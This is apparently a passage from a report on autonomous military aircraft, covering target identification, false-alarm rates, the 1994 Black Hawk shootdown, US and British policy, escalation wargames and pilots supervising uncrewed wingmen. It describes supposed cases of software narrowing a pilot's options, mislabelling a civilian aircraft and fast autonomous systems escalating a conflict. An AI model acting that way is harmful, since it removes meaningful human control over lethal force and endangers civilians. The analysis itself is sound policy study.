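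A simulator could test the claim fairly directly. Researchers would give pilots and software the same sensor data, with a phantom aircraft in some runs and two swapped tracks in others. They would freeze the simulation without warning, a long-established way to measure situation awareness, and ask both where each aircraft was, whose it was and how sure they were of each answer. They could then run the same scenarios with a pilot and the software working together. Those runs would be harder to score because, as DoD admits, its measures for such teams are neither comprehensive nor mature. The key measure would be how often the pilots and the software were each confident but wrong, especially in situations that neither had met in training.

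## Identifying the target and deciding whether to fire

Measuring how often pilots and software are confidently wrong would help to show which of them should identify aircraft. It wouldn't settle who should decide to shoot one down. People who want to keep that decision in human hands usually appeal to "human judgement", and they may be making any of three claims:

1. People decide more accurately than machines.
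2. A person must have the authority to decide, even if a machine is more accurate.
3. A person must bear responsibility for the result.

Testers can measure accuracy. If software identified 99% of aircraft correctly in realistic trials and pilots identified 95%, the claim that pilots are more accurate would be false, at least in those conditions. But the result wouldn't give the software authority to decide whom to shoot, just as being the best shot in a squadron doesn't give a pilot that authority. Nor would it show who should answer for the remaining 1%. Accuracy does have some bearing on responsibility, since a commander who turned down the better software and then shot down an airliner would have to justify that choice.

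In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan, when he led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

Ramos uses the story to argue against letting machines make lethal decisions. It is weak evidence that human judgement is accurate, because his own failed, and he accepts that software which flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The story illustrates responsibility much better. A commander who sent out an autonomous weapon could also accept the blame, but he would be answering for sending it, since he wouldn't have chosen the target.

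His argument is mainly about ground combat. He thinks autonomous weapons may work in "structured airspace", where there is little clutter to confuse the sensors. Byrnes made much the same point about FQ-X. It is a good point about detecting aircraft, but working out whose they are is a separate problem.

### Ways to identify an aircraft

Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a coded electronic query that, despite its name, can only identify friends. An aircraft's transponder replies automatically if it has the right code. Encrypted replies are hard to fake, so a correct reply is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than a missing reply is that it is hostile.

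Radar can sometimes reveal an aircraft's type. The spinning blades at the front of a jet engine change the radar echo in a pattern that depends on the engine, and software compares this pattern with a library of known ones. This works best when the target is pointing roughly towards the radar. Even a perfect match doesn't show which country the aircraft belongs to. Russia and several NATO members have all flown the MiG-29, for example.

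An aircraft's flight behaviour gives some idea of who owns it and what it is doing there. One that took off from an enemy base and is flying fast and low is more suspicious than one climbing along an airline route. But an airliner may get lost and leave its route, and an attacker may deliberately fly along an airline route.

A pilot can also fly close enough to identify the other aircraft by sight. If he can recognise a fighter from 5 kilometres and the two aircraft are closing at 600 metres per second, he has about eight seconds before they pass each other. By getting that close, he has also given up the chance to fire from a safe distance.

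The rules of engagement determine whether a crew may fire on this evidence. Air defenders commonly use three settings. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. An aircraft that ignores the query and matches nothing in the library is therefore a permitted target under weapons free but not under weapons tight, so the commander who chose the setting made much of the decision to fire before anyone detected the aircraft.

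### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose one contact in 100 is hostile, and a classifier flags 95% of hostile aircraft and 5% of the others as hostile. Out of 10,000 contacts, it flags 95 of the 100 hostile aircraft and 495 of the 9,900 others. Only 95 of the 590 flagged contacts, about 16%, are hostile.

A crew that fired at everything this classifier flagged would be wrong about five times in six, even though the manufacturer could truthfully call it 95% accurate. A pilot with the same error rates would do no better, because the problem is that hostile aircraft are rare.

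If half of all contacts were hostile, as they might be near the front in a major war, 95% of those the classifier flagged would be hostile, compared with less than 2% if only one contact in 1,000 were hostile. An exercise in which half the aircraft play the enemy is therefore a poor guide to how often the same classifier's flags would be correct on a peacetime patrol.

More checks help if their mistakes are independent. With a second check that has the same error rates, about 78% of the contacts that both checks flag are hostile. With a third, about 99% of the contacts that all three flag are hostile. But a crew that requires all three checks to flag a contact will miss about 14% of the hostile aircraft (1 − 0.95³).

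Independent checks are hard to arrange because one mistake can undermine several of them. If planners leave a friendly flight off the day's schedule, the controller may not recognise it, its crew may not have the right transponder code, and a pilot who goes to look won't expect to see a friendly aircraft.

### The Black Hawk shootdown of 1994

A similar case occurred on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15s were patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. Their pilots expected theirs to be the first allied aircraft there that day. Their radars picked up two slow, low-flying contacts, which the lead pilot twice reported to controllers aboard a radar aircraft. The controllers had earlier been tracking American helicopters in the area but didn't tell him.

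Both pilots queried the contacts electronically. In one transponder mode, the helicopters were using the wrong code for the zone. In another mode, which was encrypted, the lead pilot received a friendly reply for about a second and then nothing.

The pilots went down to look. The lead pilot flew past at high speed and called the helicopters Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. They were US Army Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks on stubby wings, which made them look a little like Hinds. The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", meaning he could see two aircraft, and the lead pilot took this as agreement. About eight minutes after the first radar contact, each pilot fired a missile, and all 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

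This case suggests that a human check is not enough. People made every decision, two trained pilots looked at the targets in daylight, and nobody was shooting at the pilots. But the wingman had heard the word "Hind" before he gave his answer, so his check was hardly independent. Both pilots also wrongly believed from the start that no friendly aircraft were in the zone. American helicopters flew there regularly, so a helicopter was more likely to be friendly than their briefing had led them to think.

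The case doesn't show that software would have done better, because a program that relied on the same schedule and transponder codes could easily have made the same mistake. Highly automated air defences have also shot down the wrong aircraft, as the cruiser Vincennes did in 1988 and Patriot batteries did in 2003. Putting the radar aircraft's tracks on the F-15s' displays, or having the lead pilot ask whether the helicopters were definitely Hinds, would probably have helped more.

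The case is also awkward for people who want a human in the loop so that somebody bears responsibility. A court martial tried one officer from the radar aircraft and acquitted him. So many people had contributed to the mistake that it was hard to hold any one of them responsible for the deaths.

### What the Pentagon requires

American policy covers accuracy, authority and responsibility separately. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, addresses accuracy by requiring realistic testing. On authority, it requires "appropriate levels" of human judgement, and weapons must keep to the time and area that their commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. On responsibility, the people who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and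 follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action, and it allows such weapons if they pass the reviews.

Officials can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make the reviews transparent. It also points out that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has been active in using armed drones. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies them to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

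The 2023 text still appears to be in force, although the deadline in the White House's order to revise it passed in early September 2026. Almost three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton's *Winning by the Rules* (2026) still treated the senior review as current. The order also requires an annual review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as the first fixed revision cycle in the directive's history. Congress may add its own rules. A Senate panel has approved some, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but that approval doesn't make them law.

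Annual revision may help with definitions, but weapons software can change much faster. Wood and Hamilton point out that engineers could retrain a model on new data from the front before testers had finished with the previous version, and that even a small change in training can alter its behaviour. They want to place legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review continues throughout development. This seems a sensible addition to the formal review, but it would be a poor replacement because companies could choose whether to ask for the advice.

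CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon to the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. If software labels a contact hostile and a pilot fires because of the label, the missile isn't autonomous under the present definition, since a person selected the target. But if the pilot couldn't check the label, the software made the key decision. A broader definition would cover this case, though it might also require officials to review much ordinary sensor software.

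### Britain's policy and the treaty talks

Britain's policy, published in 2022, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". That involvement might be real-time supervision or limits that a person sets beforehand. Britain therefore rejects a category of weapon that the American directive does not prohibit. In practice the difference may be small, because an uncrewed fighter that attacks anything hostile within an agreed area for an agreed hour could arguably satisfy either policy.

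Many governments want a treaty on autonomous weapons instead of national policies. On 21 November 2026, a conference in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended without a mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 states parties can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia argued existing law already covers these weapons. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and governments will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

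Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding agreement. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. The International Committee of the Red Cross also wants binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over force. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject three weeks before the conference ended. The treaty talks would probably have gone ahead under majority voting.

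Opponents of a new treaty are right that existing law applies. A commander may not attack civilians, whatever weapon he uses. But that law doesn't specify how long before a shot a person may approve it or how many aircraft one approval can cover, which are the most important questions for an uncrewed fighter. Supporters reply that the laws of war weren't written with automated targeting in mind. They may be right, but a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" would leave the same questions open unless the negotiators defined the term. They would first have to define the weapons, because international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

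Stop Killer Robots particularly wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people. Negotiators would have to settle whether such a ban covers a weapon that attacks crewed fighters, since a fighter is a military object but has a person inside.

### When identification isn't enough

Aircraft from rival countries often meet in peacetime. Even if a pilot identifies the other aircraft correctly, shooting it down could start a war that neither government wants.

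Suppose an aircraft approaches a patrol and may be about to attack. If the patrol holds fire and the attack comes, it loses an aircraft. If it fires and no attack was coming, it may have started a war. Let *p* be the probability of an attack, *L* the cost of losing the patrol's own aircraft and *W* the cost of firing wrongly. If a shot would certainly stop the attack, firing is better only when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or:

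*p* > *W* ÷ (*W* + *L*)

If firing wrongly is 50 times as bad as losing an uncrewed aircraft, the patrol should fire only if it is more than 98% sure of an attack. If the aircraft has a pilot aboard and losing it is ten times worse, the threshold drops to about 83%. An uncrewed aircraft can therefore wait longer before firing, provided governments care much less about losing one than about losing a crewed aircraft.

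There is some evidence that states respond more strongly to the loss of a crewed aircraft than to the loss of a drone. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia took no visible action. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. But the jet was also the second aircraft Russia had lost in quick succession, so the two cases differ by more than the presence of a crew.

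### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) ran the same imaginary crisis seven times and varied only the aircraft. The 28 participants had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. He randomly assigned them to teams of three to five, and each team played American military planners with 30 minutes to recommend a response.

In the scenario, a country called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over its neighbour Dakastan, an American ally. Four teams learned that they had lost an MQ-1 Predator drone, and the other three that they had lost an MC-12 and its crew of four.

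None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and one officer said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." All three teams that lost a crew recommended strikes. One planned to hit a single missile site from friendly airspace, and another was prepared to attack Katunian forces that got in the way of recovering the bodies.

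The result is decent evidence that the type of aircraft made a difference, at least to these American planners, although Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that seven games is a small number. If three of the teams would have recommended strikes whether the aircraft they lost was crewed or uncrewed, random assignment would have put all three in the crewed group only once in 35 times.

Their discussions suggest why. Teams that lost a drone joked about it and worried that a strike would provoke Katunia. Anger played some part for teams that lost a crewed aircraft, and one colonel said, "The gloves are off", but these teams talked more about preventing another attack and protecting America's reputation. The drone teams shared both concerns, so they didn't regard a drone as worthless.

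Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers on how to respond to the loss of a drone or a crewed aircraft, with options ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. In the crewed case, some learned that the pilot had died, and others that he had been captured or rescued. On average, officers chose a stronger response to the loss of a crewed aircraft than of a drone, even if the pilot survived. This suggests that putting a person in danger affects the response, as well as whether that person dies.

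Price probably mattered less. The MC-12 cost about $17 million and the Predator about $4 million, but the teams that lost the MC-12 didn't discuss money. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone worth $130 million. President Trump emphasised that nobody had been aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

The result may not apply directly to uncrewed fighters. The drone in the game was unarmed and flown by remote control. No opposing team could respond to the planners' moves, and a president might weigh public opinion more heavily than officers do. The game also tested how people react to losing a drone, not how an armed drone should react to a threat.

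### More incidents, but smaller ones

The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found may encourage more confrontations. If governments expect a mild response, they may shoot down drones more readily, and he found evidence of this in a separate wargame. Governments may also send drones on missions they consider too dangerous for a crew. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk he gave, calls this a moral hazard.

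Lin-Greenberg (2025) develops the argument in *The Remote Revolution* and concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether drones reduce the total number of escalations depends on the size of each effect, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Suppose ten incidents a year involve crewed aircraft and 20% of them escalate, which gives two escalations. If drones double the number of incidents but only 5% escalate, there is one escalation. If drones raise the number of incidents above 40 and 5% still escalate, there are more than two.

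Smaller incidents might also accumulate, and a government could lose patience after losing several drones. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated losses might bring a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare.

### RAND's wargame with autonomous weapons

Lin-Greenberg's teams had half an hour to discuss a strike and decide against it. Software that returned fire within two seconds would leave no time for that discussion. Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, using a RAND wargame about a future confrontation in East Asia in which both sides widely used autonomous systems.

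The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. Players also switched their weapons to autonomous settings to show resolve, much as a government might move troops to a border. The researchers thought that crewed forces might deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that allies might feel less reassured if machines replaced troops. This fits Lin-Greenberg's result, because an enemy who expects little retaliation for destroying a drone has less reason not to attack it.

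One game can show that fast weapons might cause unintended escalation, but not how often they would. The capabilities in the game were also assumed, as they were in the Mitchell Institute's games. Wong and colleagues recommended more wargames with different scenarios.

They also thought that deterrence would become harder to understand. DefenceTalk's *Future of War*, which reproduces some of their findings, explains that deterrence has mostly involved people trying to understand each other, while autonomous weapons add further kinds of understanding. For example, a pilot might turn away slowly to show that he doesn't want a fight. Another pilot would probably understand, but software trained in simulated combat might treat the turn as the start of an attack from the side.

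CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* discusses the more extreme fear of "flash wars", in which machines on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene. In the air, missile flight times would slow this exchange a little. A missile fired from 50 kilometres takes most of a minute to arrive. Commanders could in theory use that time to talk, but they would first have to stop their own software from firing back.

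### Using software to hold fire

Software that reacts quickly can also stop a shot quickly. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued since the 2000s that machines could show more restraint than soldiers because they have no life to protect. An air force could program an uncrewed aircraft to hold fire on a contact it hadn't identified, even if that meant being shot down, whereas few commanders would order a pilot to do this and few pilots would obey.

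Software could also block a pilot's shot. In 1994 the friendly reply lasted about a second, and a busy pilot could easily discount it when nothing followed. A program could have blocked the missile after any encrypted friendly reply until somebody explained it. If the radar aircraft had shared its tracks, the program could also have compared them with the contacts. Ramos wanted similar help in Afghanistan, from software that would point out contradictions and leave the decision to him.

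Suppose pilots are about to fire at 100 contacts, five of which are friendly. A program that blocks 80% of shots at friendly aircraft and 5% of the rest will save four friendly aircraft and hold up about five shots at hostile aircraft. On a tense peacetime patrol, most commanders would probably accept this.

Such a program can also block far more legitimate shots than mistaken ones if pilots rarely target friendly aircraft. If only one in 1,000 intended shots is at a friendly aircraft, the program will wrongly block about 50 of the others and have only an 80% chance of blocking the bad one. Pilots would soon learn to ignore it or want to switch it off. The designers of Auto GCAS avoided this problem by making sure it rarely interrupted. In a missile fight, a blocked shot could also get the pilot killed, so the pilot would need a way to override the program.

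An air force could keep the veto strict in a crisis and relax it in open war. It could also program its uncrewed aircraft to turn away after being attacked and wait for orders, which would give commanders some of the time that Lin-Greenberg's teams had. But a patrol that always turned away would be easy to chase off, and its commander would be under pressure to change the setting. The players in RAND's game made their weapons more autonomous during the confrontation, when a delay would have been most useful.

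## One pilot supervising several uncrewed aircraft

If an uncrewed aircraft needs human approval to fire, someone must be free to give it. The US Air Force plans to give this job to fighter pilots, starting with F-22 pilots. They can't steer several other aircraft while flying their own, so they assign tasks to their uncrewed wingmen and leave the steering to software.

### Tasks instead of steering

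In February 2026 an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone, from his cockpit. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), he had it perform tactical manoeuvres, change its route, fly patrols and simulate attacks. To order a patrol, a pilot needs to choose little more than the aircraft, the place and the height, and the software fills in the headings, speeds and turns.

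Assigning patrols as tasks saves the pilot a lot of work. Suppose an uncrewed wingman flies back and forth along a 40-kilometre line at 250 metres per second. Each leg takes 160 seconds, so a pilot steering it himself would have to turn it about 22 times an hour. With four wingmen, he would make about 90 turns an hour, compared with giving four orders if he assigned the patrols as tasks.

*Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (Penney, 2022) distinguishes directive control from descriptive control. Roughly, a directive order specifies an action, such as turning north, while a descriptive order specifies a result, such as keeping a radar aircraft from coming any closer. A descriptive order can replace a dozen directive ones, but the pilot must then predict what the wingman will do. Penney, a former F-16 pilot, wants crews to be able to switch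 between the two during a mission.

The wingmen also send back information, such as their position, fuel, remaining weapons and what their sensors have detected, and sometimes they need a decision from the pilot. Trevithick reports that designers have concentrated on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit, though a pilot has to look down to use one. Penney wants the controls built into the fighter's own software. General Cropsey's model is the mobile phone, which is complex inside but simple to use.

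The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that only a human operator may decide to release a weapon. In the same announcement, General Dale White says a CCA can carry out the firing sequence by itself "within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements agree if the pilot approves a particular shot and the software then prepares and launches the missile. But if the parameters could be an area and a time limit, the software would be making much of the decision to fire.

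The announcement also says that the operator keeps command of the aircraft "at all times", which can't be literally true when the radio link fails. The wingman then needs instructions stored on board, which could be to go home, fly to a meeting point or carry on with its last task. The instructions also have to set how long it waits before doing so. If it turned for home immediately, it would leave the fight over a two-second interruption, but if it waited a minute, it would fly another 15 kilometres, possibly towards the enemy.

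Penney wants the Air Force to prepare plans for lost communications. Those plans would have to cover a shot that the pilot approved just before the link dropped, because the pilot can no longer cancel it. An approval that expired after ten seconds would reduce the danger.

### How pilots and airmen controlled CCAs in 2026

In April, airmen from the Experimental Operations Unit, which develops tactics for CCAs, flew Anduril's YFQ-44A from a simulated forward base in California. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA* reports that they used a rugged laptop to upload mission plans, start taxi and take-off, and send new orders in flight. According to Anduril, the aircraft needed only "a handful" of maintainers with a few days' training.

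This was a useful test of whether ordinary airmen, rather than engineers, could run the aircraft. But the operators were on the ground, so it couldn't show how a pilot would cope with supervising the aircraft while flying a fighter. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Edwards hosts Collaborative Combat Aircraft exercise* (2026), doesn't give the number of flights or orders, or how often something went wrong.

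In July the unit took both CCA prototypes to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where they flew several missions and shared the local airspace with crewed aircraft, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Conducts ACE Exercise with CCAs at Creech AFB* (2026). Staff from the Air Force's operational test centre came to watch, much earlier than they would in a normal programme. Crewed fighters also flew in formation with the prototypes that summer but didn't control them.

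A fighter pilot first controlled a CCA in early October. The Air Force described the F-22 pilot as a "quarterback" giving "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A" (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The aircraft's software interpreted the orders and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). General Atomics had paid for a similar demonstration with an MQ-20 a year earlier (TWZ, *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission*), so the October flight was new more for the aircraft than for the method.

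The Air Force plans to use the October data to improve the software and prepare further tests. It hasn't disclosed how many orders the pilot gave, how long each one took, whether the software misinterpreted any or whether his own flying got worse. He had only one wingman, so he never had to choose which to attend to first. Stassis reported that several CCAs flew long-range tactics together later that month, but that flight was mainly a test of their software.

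The Emerald Flag exercise, now under way in Florida, should be more demanding. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that CCAs would join older fighters and stealth fighters in an attack on enemy air power, and would go through a whole engagement sequence live for the first time. He expected the CCA part to be small. Trevithick and Altman quote him as saying that what people learned about trusting the aircraft would be as valuable as technical answers, such as whether the radio or the target designation button worked.

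The prototypes can't refuel in the air, so their flight of roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to the exercise gives outsiders a better idea of their range. The number of aircraft each pilot will direct in the exercise is not public.

### Neglect time and interaction time

There is a standard way to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before it stops doing its job acceptably. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it and get it going again. The estimate is:

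number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose each wingman can manage alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the pilot's attention. After attending to one, the pilot has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough time for four others. The estimate is therefore 60 ÷ 15 + 1, or five wingmen. If each can manage alone for only 20 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the estimate is 20 ÷ 20 + 1, or two.

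This approach came from research on ground robots. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024), a study with pilots at the drone-delivery company Wing, notes that more autonomy can offset the fall in performance as one pilot takes on more aircraft. In the formula, more autonomy means a longer neglect time. A delivery drone on a quiet route might need very little attention for minutes, but a wingman near an enemy fighter would probably need attention more often.

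The formula overestimates how many wingmen a fighter pilot can handle because it assumes he spends all his time on them. Five wingmen at 15 seconds each take up the whole 75-second cycle, which leaves him no time to look at his own instruments. If flying and fighting his own aircraft takes half his time, he can handle only half as many wingmen. The times in this table are invented, and the last column is rounded down.

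| Stage of the mission | Neglect time | Interaction time | Standard estimate | Estimate with half the pilot's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | 225 seconds | 15 seconds | 16 | 8 |
| Patrolling | 60 seconds | 15 seconds | 5 | 2 |
| Fighting | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 | 1 |

Trevithick writes that proposals for the number of CCAs per crewed fighter have ranged from three to eight, and that the Air Force's current figure is unclear. If each interaction takes 15 seconds and the pilot can spend half their time on these interactions, each of eight wingmen would have to operate without input for 225 seconds at a time. In that time, two fighters closing at 600 metres per second would get 135 kilometres nearer to each other. One pilot might realistically supervise eight wingmen on the way to a fight, but expecting this during the fight seems very optimistic.

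The formula also assumes that the wingmen need the pilot one at a time. In a fight, they are likely to meet the same enemy formation and need permission to fire at about the same time. If four requests arrive together and each takes 15 seconds, the pilot answers them after 15, 30, 45 and 60 seconds. If each shot is available for only 20 seconds, three of the answers come too late, even though the formula's estimate for those times was that one pilot could supervise five wingmen.

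Software could combine the four requests into one, but the pilot would then approve four shots with 15 seconds' thought. It could also put the most urgent request first, which might save the most important shot but wouldn't shorten the queue.

### What simulator studies have found

One experiment measured how supervising uncrewed aircraft affects a pilot's flying. In an F-18 simulator, 34 military fighter aviators flew in close formation for three five-minute sessions. They had no other task in one session, used a targeting camera in another and supervised uncrewed aircraft in the third. Both extra tasks made their formation flying less accurate, and supervising the uncrewed aircraft was significantly harder than using the camera. Practice may explain some of the difference, since fighter crews already use targeting cameras. Close formation is also an unusually severe test because the pilot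 can hardly look away from the next aircraft.

Another experiment was closer to the job the Air Force has in mind. Nine experienced former military pilots each flew four simulated engagements against four opponents, commanding three uncrewed aircraft while flying their own fighter. These 36 engagements were enough to reveal problems with the software but too few to set an air force's limit on how many aircraft one pilot can command. The researchers wanted to develop software that would make three wingmen manageable, and they did not test other numbers.

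*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* compared a team of three running three drones with one person running all three with the help of software tools. The eight participants were ground operators with four to eight years' experience who, unlike a pilot, did not also have to fly an aircraft. The single operator missed 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving the area, while the team missed 1%. But the single operator reported the same vehicle more than once in 8% of cases, compared with 25% for the team, and had the mission running steadily after 3.5 minutes instead of 13.

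A commander might accept missing two more vehicles in every 100 to free two people for other work. That trade would be worse if one of the missed vehicles were a fighter about to shoot. The operators could also give the drones their full attention, so a pilot, who also has to fly, would probably miss more.

Counting misses reveals a problem only after it has happened. Experimenters have also interrupted pilots to ask where one of their drones was, and timed how long the pilots' eyes took to find it on the display. A pilot who takes longer with each extra drone may be losing track of them even if he hasn't made a mistake yet.

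Physiological signals might give an earlier warning of overload. In *Mental Workload Estimation Based on Physiological Features for Pilot-UAV Teaming Applications*, participants flew a simulated search-and-rescue mission while drones interrupted them with a beep and nine small grey pictures. They had to say whether any picture showed a person, and they also had a memory task. If software could recognise overload from signals such as heart rate, an uncrewed wingman could delay minor requests until the pilot was less busy.

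*A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* reports that these signals differ a good deal from person to person, and that results from controlled experiments don't transfer well to real operations. It adds that automation can shift a pilot's work away from steering and towards interpreting information instead of removing it, and that the pilot may still have to step in at short notice when something rare goes wrong.

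Better design can reduce the load, though. Penney writes that the makers of the F-4, a 1960s fighter, worried so much about its complicated radar that they added a second cockpit for someone to run it. Its successor, the F-15, needed only one person because designers had improved the controls and computers did more of the processing. An air force could also return to two-person crews, with the second person directing the wingmen, but the F-22 has only one seat.

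### The dispute over tethering

The Air Force has changed its mind about how much autonomy CCAs should have. Browne and colleagues recount that in early 2023 senior leaders wanted them to operate "untethered with a high level of autonomy". By late 2024 the plan was to control them tightly through a line-of-sight radio link. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said a CCA that lost communications would return to base by default, "which takes them out of the fight".

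Browne and colleagues consider this an unacknowledged retreat. The original reason for autonomy was that an enemy would jam the radio, which is when a tethered aircraft is least useful. Tethering also makes the pilot supervise unreliable machines when he is already under extreme strain. The researchers suspect that many of the studies behind the Air Force's plans would need to be redone, because those studies assumed untethered aircraft, or tethered ones that hardly ever made mistakes.

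They also argue that tethering makes the controlling fighter a high-value target. If one pilot directs four CCAs that all return to base when they lose contact with him, an enemy who shoots him down removes five aircraft from the battle with one missile. Radar aircraft are already high-value targets, but the fighters they direct can keep fighting without them.

The Air Force could reduce this risk by handing wingmen that have lost their pilot to another pilot. Trevithick and Altman report that the American services want to be able to pass control of their drones back and forth during operations. But if the second pilot already has four wingmen, he would then have eight, during a fight in which he might manage only one or two. The handover would help mainly if the added wingmen needed almost no input from him.

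Supporters of tethering argue that it makes responsibility easier to trace. If a pilot has to approve each shot over a working link, investigators can later establish who approved it and what his display showed. With an untethered aircraft, they might be able to identify only a commander who set some limits hours earlier. Tethering offers a real advantage here if the pilot had time to consider the shot. If it was the fourth request in a minute, investigators would know who approved it but could hardly call the approval considered judgement.

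The other argument is that trust has to grow gradually. Stassis (2026) reports in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* that Kendall, now out of office, thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to building it. Keeping the wingmen under close control while pilots learn how they behave is a sensible way to begin. In 2022, before either CCA prototype had flown, an Air Force operator quoted by Penney had seen "some great tech demos" but thought the capability was barely further along than PowerPoint. A pilot today who has only watched demonstrations might reasonably feel the same.

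Browne and colleagues accept that tethering might be acceptable for early experiments, but they object to building a force on it. They seem right if losing the link stops every task, but a wingman could keep jamming, searching or acting as a decoy without a link and need one only to fire. The enemy would then gain much less by shooting down the controller or jamming his radio. The Air Force would still lose the use of the wingmen's missiles, so it would have to decide whether a decoy that can't shoot is worth sending on alone.

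The need for line of sight also still allows long distances between aircraft. Two aircraft at 10,000 metres stay above each other's horizon until they are roughly 800 kilometres apart. Jamming and the risk that a transmission will reveal the fighter's position are likely to limit the link long before the horizon does.

### Whether the pilot is still in charge

Writers on military AI often compare a human–machine team to a centaur, in which a human head directs an animal's body, and Helsing used the name for its Gripen software. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke expect machines to direct people in future teams, which would make the teams closer to a minotaur, with a bull's head on a human body.

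They argue that because computers have become good at many kinds of thinking faster than robots have become good at moving and handling things, an army may get better results by letting software make the tactical decisions and having soldiers carry them out. If the software's orders also save soldiers' lives, a commander who ignores them will have to justify doing so.

Half of this argument is weaker in the air, because software can already fly an aircraft well and so doesn't need a pilot's body as it might need a soldier's. An air force convinced that machines make better decisions could fly without pilots. But air forces will keep their crewed fighters for decades, and the pilots in them will increasingly get advice from software.

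In Centaur's flights, the software flew the Gripen and cued the pilot to fire, so the pilot's main part in the shot was pressing the trigger. Suppose he has eight seconds to fire after the cue. If he needs five seconds to check the target's identity, he has time to do so and refuse the shot if necessary. But if he needs 20 seconds to work out whether the enemy is attacking or turning for home, he has to accept the software's assessment of that or lose the shot.

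Researchers could use a simulator to test how often a pilot really decides. They could give him 100 cues and make ten of them bad in ways he has time to detect. If he followed 99, he must have followed at least nine of the bad ones, and it would be hard to call him the decision-maker. If he refused eight of the bad ones and followed nearly all the others, his high rate of agreement would show only that most of the cues were good.

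Pilots may feel pressure from other people to follow the software's cues. A pilot who ignores a cue and loses the enemy has to defend his choice, while one who follows a bad cue can say that the software recommended it. Unless squadrons treat both mistakes alike, pilots will learn that following cues is safer for their careers.

Software can also direct a pilot by limiting the options it shows him. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a hypothetical drone that rapidly gives its supervisor a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that the software has mislabelled. A pilot in a hurry may not notice the error. In the search-and-rescue experiment, participants even had to put the drones' requests ahead of flying their own aircraft.

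Even so, the pilot is not quite a minotaur, because he or his commander still decides where the wingmen go, what they are trying to achieve and when to give up, usually while there is time to think. Sparrow and Henschke's description fits the last seconds before a shot much better than the whole mission. To keep it from fitting more of the mission, an air force would have to make sure that the pilot's earlier orders limit what the software can recommend later.

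### Debriefing a wingman that wasn't in the room

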